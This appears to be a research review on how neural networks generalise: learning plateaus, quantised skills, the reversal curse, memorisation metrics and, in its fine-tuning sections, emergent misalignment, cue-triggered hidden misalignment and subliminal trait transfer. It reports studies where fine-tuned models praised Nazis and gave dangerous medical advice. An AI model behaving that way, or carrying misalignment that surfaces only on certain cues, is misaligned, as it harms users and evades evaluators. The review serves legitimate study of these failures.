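A one-layer network begins learning every pattern immediately and has no plateau. In the two-layer network, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without slowing the climb that follows. For s = 1, reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays the curve by about 3.5 units of time, while the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units. The climb therefore takes up a smaller share of the training run and looks more abrupt.

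This staggered learning can also make a network generalise wrongly for a time. In the example with four living things, the two-layer network starts to predict that the salmon can fly, but the error disappears with further training. At that point the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet fish from birds, so it extends the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary error.

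Saxe and colleagues tested the formula by simulating networks as they learned 1,000 features of 32 items. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, as did a network with nonlinear neurons. The researchers caution that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives both S-shaped and plain exponential learning curves for deep linear networks, depending on the starting weights. In the equations above, for example, if a starts large and b starts near zero, b grows quickly from the first step and there is no plateau.

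The derivation explains a jump in what a network has learned about its training data, but not a delay between training and held-out accuracy, because every item in the example is in the training set. The derivation may still help explain grokking. In their simulation, Varma and colleagues made the general table slow by multiplying two trainable numbers that both started at or near zero. This shows that multiplication can cause the slowness their theory requires, but not that it does so in a real network.

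### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Language contains an enormous number of patterns, and a model that learned each one suddenly could still have a smooth overall loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that what a model learns divides into separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently useful ones first. The chance that a token requires the k-th quantum follows a power law:

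p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that require it, the average loss of a model that has learned n quanta exceeds the minimum by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

Take α = 1, so the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Scaled to add up to 1, they are about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three quanta. Let the loss on a token be 5 bits before the model learns the quantum it requires and 1 bit afterwards:

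| Quanta learned | Average loss above the minimum, in bits | Drop in average loss from the latest quantum, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.00024 |
| 1,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0000024 |

Learning the hundredth quantum cuts the loss on the tokens that require it from 5 bits to 1, as suddenly as learning the first did for its tokens. But only about six tokens in 100,000 require the hundredth, so the average loss barely changes. Beyond the first few quanta, each tenfold increase in the number learned reduces the remaining loss by a factor of about ten, which produces the smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

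If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many quanta. But if a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum and α = 1, the text must be 100 times as long to contain enough examples of a quantum ten times further down the list. In general, the remaining loss falls as N^(−α) for N parameters and as D^(−α/(α+1)) for D training examples.

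Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task with 500 subtasks to confirm that this can happen. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. They gave the subtasks power-law frequencies with α = 0.4. As they increased the training data or the width of the network, loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and average loss followed a power law. But they had built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the task, so the result provides little evidence about language.

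*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) connects this task with deep linear networks. *Position* (2025) explains that learning a skill in this approach corresponds to learning one pattern along an S-shaped curve. A more frequent skill is a stronger pattern, so the network learns it sooner. The model has the skill functions built in and assumes that no two are active at once, so it explains when a network picks up a skill but not how it discovers one.

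### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. More often it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as several quanta contributing to the same prediction.

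That interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp drop is consistent with one quantum and a gradual decline with many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also acknowledge that, with only one run at each size, random differences between runs could have produced some of the sharp drops.

They also tested how often models use each quantum. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses would respond similarly to changes in the model's parameters. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. If each group represents a quantum, the group sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies of use.

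The theory predicted a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, and the measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible. The test is weak, however, because slopes within that uncertainty imply very different reductions in loss as models grow. A slope of −1.08 means that loss falls by about 17% when a model becomes ten times larger, while −1.24 would mean about 42%.

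*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another. This model fits published scaling results better in one respect, but the paper does not claim that it describes them fully.

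The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A skill could then be learned late because it depends on another, regardless of its own frequency.

Researchers can use the theory's formulas without settling whether skills are discrete. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses them to derive a law for how loss depends on both model size and the amount of unique text. Even if that law fits real models well, a process with no discrete skills could produce the same curve.

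### Links that join into one cluster

A model can sometimes combine facts that never appeared together. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) compare this with percolation, in which a large connected cluster suddenly appears as random links are added to a network of points.

Suppose the training text includes "a man walks", "a lawyer walks" and "a man is tall". "Lawyer" and "tall" never occur together, but a path connects them: lawyer, walks, man, tall. A model that has learned that these words belong to one class can infer that a lawyer may be tall. When the text contains few links, most words sit in small separate clusters and few such inferences are possible. Past a certain density of links, one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of the words.

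A rough calculation gives the threshold. Let a class have E entities, such as "lawyer", and K properties, such as "tall", with each possible link present with probability q. An entity then has about qK properties, and each of those leads to about qE other entities. The cluster keeps growing if one entity leads on average to more than one other, which means q²EK > 1, or

q > 1/√(EK)

The threshold is about √(EK) links in total. With E = 90 entities and K = 1,800 properties, that is about 402 of the 162,000 possible links, or 0.25%.

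Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer on an invented language with ten classes of this size. Within about 100 training steps, the model began to produce grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its success at giving entities valid descriptive properties stayed just above the 10% expected by chance for longer, then climbed to 30–35%. The researchers calculate that memorising the entity–property pairs it had seen could have raised this to 20% at most, so the model was inferring pairs it had not seen.

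The theory predicts that the number of steps before the climb starts is proportional to √K, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the wait. When the researchers varied the number of properties, the start of the climb did move in this way. But the theory does not predict the step at which the climb starts, because it does not specify how long a model takes to learn one link.

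A related ability, putting the scrambled words of a descriptive sentence back in order, did not follow the prediction. Its starting point moved in proportion to K^1.5, so four times as many properties would make the wait eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues leave this unexplained, but suggest that the model also needs time to learn how to unscramble sentences.

Natural language is harder to model. The invented language never links a telephone to a property that only humans have, so its classes stay separate. Ordinary text contains phrases such as "time flies", and one such link would connect two classes. A model that treated every connected pair as valid would then accept almost any pair, so a model of natural language must also account for the number and strength of the links.

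### From small networks to language models

The accounts differ in how realistic their tests were and in what they leave unexplained:

| Account | Networks tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | One-layer transformers on modular arithmetic and rearrangements | Why the rule is slow to learn, and why some networks generalise without weight decay |
| Competing timescales | Two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic | What determines the two speeds in a new set-up |
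| Deep linear networks | Simulated linear networks and a simple nonlinear one | Held-out cases |
| Discrete skills | Networks on an artificial task, and Pythia language models | How skills depend on one another, and whether they are discrete |
| Percolation | A transformer on an invented language | How the network makes an inference, and links between classes |

Only the discrete-skill account has been tested directly on real language models, and the result was compatible with it but did not rule out a smooth alternative. Kangaslahti and colleagues later found sharp changes that do not show in the average loss, which fits the account's central idea. However, a jump in this theory need not be an inductive leap, because a quantum can be a single memorised fact.

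The circuit-efficiency account has the best record of predictions made in advance, but it may not carry over to language models. Varma and colleagues point out that the sharp change in modular arithmetic depends on there being no mechanism in between a memorised list, which is learned quickly but is inefficient, and a rule, which is learned slowly but is efficient. They expect the many mechanisms a language model needs for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks to vary widely in both learning speed and efficiency. Efficient rules could then replace stored examples at many times during training, with no single visible moment when the model starts to generalise.

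## Fine-tuning experiments in which a narrow lesson spreads

The mathematical accounts mostly concern test cases that look like the training examples. But fine-tuning a language model on one kind of example sometimes changes how it answers completely different kinds of questions.

### Conclusions that no training document states

In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion whose premises appeared only in training, without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. The right answer, Camilo José Cela, follows from Swift's birth year and the winner of that year's prize. A model has probably not memorised this combination, but Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure.

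Researchers have more control when they invent the facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between real cities and five places given invented names. "City 50337", for example, was 2,300 km from Istanbul, 9,000 km from Seoul and 10,200 km from Lima. One distance puts a city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third decides between them. The researchers left out real cities within 2,000 km of these places and added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

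One of the five invented names, "City 50337", stood for Paris. Across all five, ten fine-tuned models gave the right city 56% of the time on average, though no training example had named it. The models were also asked about local food, which depends on knowing the country, and they gave the right answer a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

In a second task, the model learned 19 simple functions, each under a random six-letter name. Most of what it saw about a function was single results, such as an input of 19 giving 6 when the function divides by three and rounds down. The researchers then tested it in other ways:

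| Test | Probability of a correct answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition in code | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Choose the right description in words | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Find an input that gives a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Apply one function to another's result | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The baseline for writing definitions accounts for lucky guesses, since a model might answer "x + 14" fairly often whatever function it is asked about. Treutlein and colleagues kept "x + 14" as the target but shuffled the names in the questions, and measured how often the model still gave that answer. Picking one of the 19 definitions at random would score 1/19, or about 0.05. The gap between the model's score of 0.43 and the baseline of 0.03 shows that the model had linked definitions to particular names.

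The model might still have worked out the function during the test by recalling training examples. To check, the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. This model did worse than the fine-tuned one on all five tasks and essentially failed three. Going from 10 to 200 examples made little or no difference. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the function during training. However, the comparison was uneven because fine-tuning supplied about 5,000 relevant examples per function, and the researchers did not let the other model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

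The leap was also unreliable. The models struggled to define functions that combine multiplication with addition, such as 5x + 3. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, the models beat the baseline at identifying the pair but were still usually wrong. They did better at combining weak evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. For 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities the model gave to the two options identified the right coin.

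### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models fail to make some much simpler leaps. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When training presented the description first, as in this example, the model could supply the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When training presented the name first, the model supplied the right description 50% of the time and the right name 0% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

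Paraphrasing each fact 30 times did not help models reverse it, and neither did using a larger dataset or a different model size. Yet models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

The training objective may explain this. Training on "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" raises the probability of the name after the description. The loss on that sentence has no term for the probability of the description after the name, and a network can change the first probability without changing the second. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation with the finding that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reversal by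 also training on text in reverse order, with names left intact. They note that more data alone does not solve the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they asked the second question only about parents GPT-4 had already identified, so the two figures cover different sets of people. They also did not know in which order the two names had appeared in GPT-4's training text.

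In the function task, the model could find an input from an output after training only in the other direction, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to invert functions in pretraining. Once it represents a function as "x + 14", subtracting 14 is a familiar step, but no general rule leads from Uriah Hawthorne to "Abyssal Melodies". These leaps may therefore depend on whether the model learned the missing step in pretraining.

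Models can also learn a claim without learning that it is false, which researchers in 2026 called negation neglect. The LessWrong user gabeorosan fine-tuned models on false documents with different introductions. A flat statement that the document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, made the model considerably less likely to treat the claims as true. The experiments were informal and run by one person, but the result is plausible because training lowers the loss on the false sentences, and this can happen even if what the model learns does not depend on the denial at the start of the document.

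### From insecure code to unrelated harm

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour in a model fine-tuned only on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

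*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the behaviour had spread.

In the original tests, two control datasets did not produce emergent misalignment, which shows that the effect requires more than training on code. One contains secure answers to coding requests. The other, called "educational", contains insecure answers that the user requested for a legitimate reason. In a pair of examples from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the ordinary request is for a user-profile form, while the educational one asks for the same form with detectable flaws, to test a security scanner.

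Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on newer models. They used the eight selected questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
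| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect is large in all four models, but fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen scores. For Qwen3, the drop with secure code was about a third as large as the drop with insecure code, so a study without this control would overstate the effect of the security flaws.

Smaller models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared the insecure and secure versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Only the insecure versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse with both seeds. Three other models were significantly worse with one seed. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they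 did not differ significantly from the secure version. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early avoids misalignment, but a difference too small to detect could already have been present, and under adversarial prompts an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Other kinds of bad example have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded wrong ones. A reward is only a number, so it can convey much less than the earlier training examples could. Another model had written most of those examples after being told to give bad answers, and its text might have conveyed more than the visible mistakes.

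Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, avoided model-written answers by fine-tuning on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the harm therefore seems to arise because fine-tuning disturbs a model's earlier safety training, even when the examples are good.

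### Misalignment that appears only with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent remedies work only on ordinary test questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Adding a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

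In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user bored on a road trip.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 harmless examples when the prompt contained a coding cue. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset, which had seemed safe, also became misaligned when the test prompts resembled its training prompts. The misalignment had spread from code to other subjects, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data in some way.

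### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

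Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α scales the change. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 reduces the number of learned values from 16.8 million to about 66,000.

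Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 student model mentioned wolves in its answers after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
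| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference can be extremely strong, but it nearly disappears when the system prompt changes. It also peaks at an intermediate LoRA rank and vanishes when the researchers train all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI does not disclose its method, while Costa and Vicente describe it as training all the weights. If Costa and Vicente are right, subliminal learning does not require LoRA.

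A short calculation shows why it could matter whether teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose they start with identical parameters, and fine-tuning shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let g be the slope of one output, such as the score for a digit, with respect to the parameters. The teacher's output changes by about g·Δ. Training the student to match it, with learning rate η, shifts the student's parameters by η(g·Δ)g. The overlap between the two shifts is

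η(g·Δ)g · Δ = η(g·Δ)²

The square of g·Δ is never negative, so to a first approximation the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. For an example with two parameters, suppose Δ = (0.3, −0.1), g = (1, 2) and η = 1. Here g·Δ is 0.1, and the student shifts by (0.1, 0.2). Its second parameter moves away from the teacher's value, but the dot product of the whole shift with Δ is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is positive.

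If the student starts from a different model, its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, and the guarantee does not hold. Researchers now use this to avoid subliminal learning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave teachers and students different base models.

The calculation does not predict the size of the effect. It also does not directly apply to the wolf experiment, where the teacher's preference came from a prompt, with no change to its parameters. For that case, Nief and colleagues cite evidence that the trait is passed on through the few digits on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those digits out of the student's training removed the effect.

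### One added direction

Fine-tuning may produce such wide leaps by making a simple change inside the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, argue that LoRA, a fine-tuning method, often does little more than add a steering vector to a token's vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's later computations in one direction.

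Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose either the safer or the riskier of two options, with neither option labelled as such. The model then described itself as cautious or risk-taking, in line with its training. The researchers recorded the vector that a single-layer LoRA added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost exactly along one line. A single steering vector trained directly, without LoRA, produced the self-descriptions at least as well. For the safe model, the words closest to the added direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

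The lesson could spread if the model already has a direction for caution, because pushing along that direction improves the training answers and also changes everything else that depends on caution.

The evidence is weaker for the invented cities and functions. In these tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the invented name, which is more like giving a new word a meaning than changing the whole model. LoRA applied to every layer hardly generalised on these tasks, so their explanation covers a different version from the one that most needed explaining. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors for the same function.

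For emergent misalignment, the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening one called the "toxic persona" made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A single direction can therefore produce the behaviour, though fine-tuning may also change other things.

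It also does not explain why training settles on a general direction when a narrow change would fit the examples equally well, which is another case of underdetermination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No run fitted the advice as well as the others while showing much less broad misalignment. This suggests an inductive bias towards the general solution, at least for one model and one dataset.

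### Associations with and without a cause

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to associate any two facts that occur together, whether or not one explains the other. They fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data gave one fact about every person, such as living in Paris, but a second fact, such as speaking French, for only 20% of them. They then tested whether the models gave the second fact for the other 80%. In other versions, the link was arbitrary; for example, everyone from a certain country used the same programming language.

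The researchers ranked the right answer among ten candidates by the probability the model gave it, with 0 as the top rank. For real cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13, so the models were almost always right. For the four arbitrary kinds of link, the average ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Five of the ten candidates were the right kind of answer, so a model that guessed among those five would average 2. By that standard, the models learned the arbitrary link in 17 of 20 cases, although sometimes only weakly.

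Huang and colleagues call these answers hallucinations, but every training example followed the arbitrary rule, so a careful statistician might make the same prediction. The experiment shows most clearly that a link is easier to learn when it is consistent with pretraining.

They also analysed a one-layer transformer and traced the leap to the way it multiplies two weight matrices together. Gradient descent on such a product favours a combined matrix with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low when the rows follow a shared pattern. A tiny table shows the effect. Anna and Ben both have the first fact, Anna has the second, and Ben's second entry is missing:

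| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap with 0 gives a nuclear norm of about 2.24, while filling it with 1 gives exactly 2, the minimum. Training that favours a small nuclear norm therefore fills the gap with 1, which means that Ben speaks French. If a model adjusted each entry separately, starting from 0, the missing entry would stay at 0. In the researchers' experiments, a transformer with the two matrices merged into one also failed to make this inference.

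This account explains why a few examples are enough and why the inference ignores causes. It doesn't explain emergent misalignment by itself, because the fine-tuning data never pair insecure code with praise for Nazis, so any such association must come from pretraining.

### A character learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests what that association might be. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what the assistant is like, and the model shifts towards the sort of character who would have written the answer in that example.

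This could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful assistant slips unrequested security flaws into one answer in 100, and a malicious one into half its answers. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of malice is 5% after one such answer, 71% after two, and 99% after three. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of assistant would have supplied them and the odds would not have changed, which matches the original result with the educational dataset.

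Other evidence is also consistent with the misalignment drawing on pretraining. The "toxic persona" feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features that drive misalignment and found recurring stories about villains. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared models' behaviour on individual questions before and after fine-tuning. The misaligned model tended to behave worse on the questions where the pretrained model had also behaved worse, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

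Two findings fit persona selection less well. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 different characters while answering a questionnaire about moral values. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Changing only the model's default character would not make it worse at playing others. But training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so much of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente think their result adds to persona selection rather than refuting it.

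The more serious problem involves inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Persona selection predicts that this will prevent misalignment, and on ordinary questions it does. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the added instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. If the model were only inferring a character from what a request means, an opposite request should not have this effect, so a learned association between the form of the prompt and the behaviour is a better explanation.

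Marks and colleagues attribute some other odd behaviour, such as elementary arithmetic mistakes, to a model's limited skill at portraying its character. That may be right, but it makes their account harder to refute. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. It explains little about City 50337, where the model learned about a place rather than a speaker.

The three explanations are partly compatible. An added direction could represent the concept of a villainous character, and the model could have built that concept from associations during pretraining. Evidence that steering works is therefore not enough to choose between them.

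### Narrow training as a poor stand-in

Researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models as "model organisms", simplified stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces in a model's internal activity. These traces revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text, and they masked the traces of ordinary chat training.

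Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The methods produced the quirk about equally often, but techniques for reading a model's internals gave very different results depending on the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training data, and generally much harder when a student model had learned it from a teacher model's answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, so findings about the damaged model may not carry over to others.

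The added-direction explanation is the most vulnerable to this problem, because Wang, Engels and colleagues based it on LoRA training on narrow tasks. Teaching a model the same preference for safe options, with the examples mixed into ordinary training data, would show whether the single direction comes from the lesson or from the narrowness of the training.

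## Tests that separate generalisation from recall

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose the training examples, so they know which answers the model has already seen. Pretraining text is far too large for anyone to know this, and a model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or stored it. To tell which, researchers first need a measurable definition of memorisation. The same passage can count as memorised under one of the three main definitions but not under another.

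### Continuing a passage word for word

The simplest test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, use the first 50 tokens as the prompt and count a passage as memorised if the next 50 all match. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million passages from each of six sources, in one pass over each set. The share it could reproduce ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for Enron emails, excluding passages it could already reproduce before fine-tuning. In another model family, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the share by roughly 2.5 to 7.

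Testing for recall by asking a model to complete a training passage can give both false positives and false negatives. A model may complete a passage it has never seen because the passage is predictable, as when the prompt asks it to repeat "cat" 1,000 times. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. With a large enough training set, the models completed training passages hardly more often than held-out ones, so their successes came from generalisation.

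A model may also store information about a passage without being able to recite it. In some of the same experiments, the models reproduced no training passages, but the researchers could still use the loss to identify which passages had been in the training set. Their accuracy score was 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Training with and without one example

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a model's performance on a passage depends on having trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

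mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in the document that a model predicts correctly. Invented figures for three documents show how the score works:

| Document | Accuracy with it in training | Accuracy without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe with unusual quantities | 85% | 30% | 0.55 |
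| A notice that follows a common template | 92% | 89% | 0.03 |
| Garbled text | 12% | 10% | 0.02 |

Only the recipe counts as memorised. The notice is easy to predict from similar notices, and the garbled text is too hard to learn even when the model trains on it.

Retraining a model for every document would be too slow, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. A document's score is how much more accurately the models trained on it predicted its text, on average, than the other models did. In a collection of news articles, an old report typed in capitals scored 0.65, a story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a notice about stock options, which had near-copies with other company names and prices, scored 0.04.

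Near-copies lower the score because a model trained without one copy has usually trained on others. If a document has ten copies and each model trains on a quarter of the data, a model that lacks one copy has a 92% chance (1 − 0.75⁹) of training on at least one of the other nine. Zhang and colleagues intended this effect because they wanted to separate rare details from common text. But a test question copied onto many websites would also score near zero, even if the model could answer it only by recall.

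Training hundreds of large models is also impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a cheaper measure.

### Memorisation in bits

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as stored information. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorisation of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

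H is the number of bits needed to encode x using the models listed after the bar. A model that gives x a probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, and when two models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹²⁰. The passage then takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 120 with both, so the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. If the passage is "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" followed by the answer, a reference model that can calculate the answer already predicts it well, so little counts as memorised.

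The result depends on the reference used for comparison. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model, trained on a much bigger collection that included the same passages. If the reference model has also stored a passage, the measure counts that stored detail as general knowledge.

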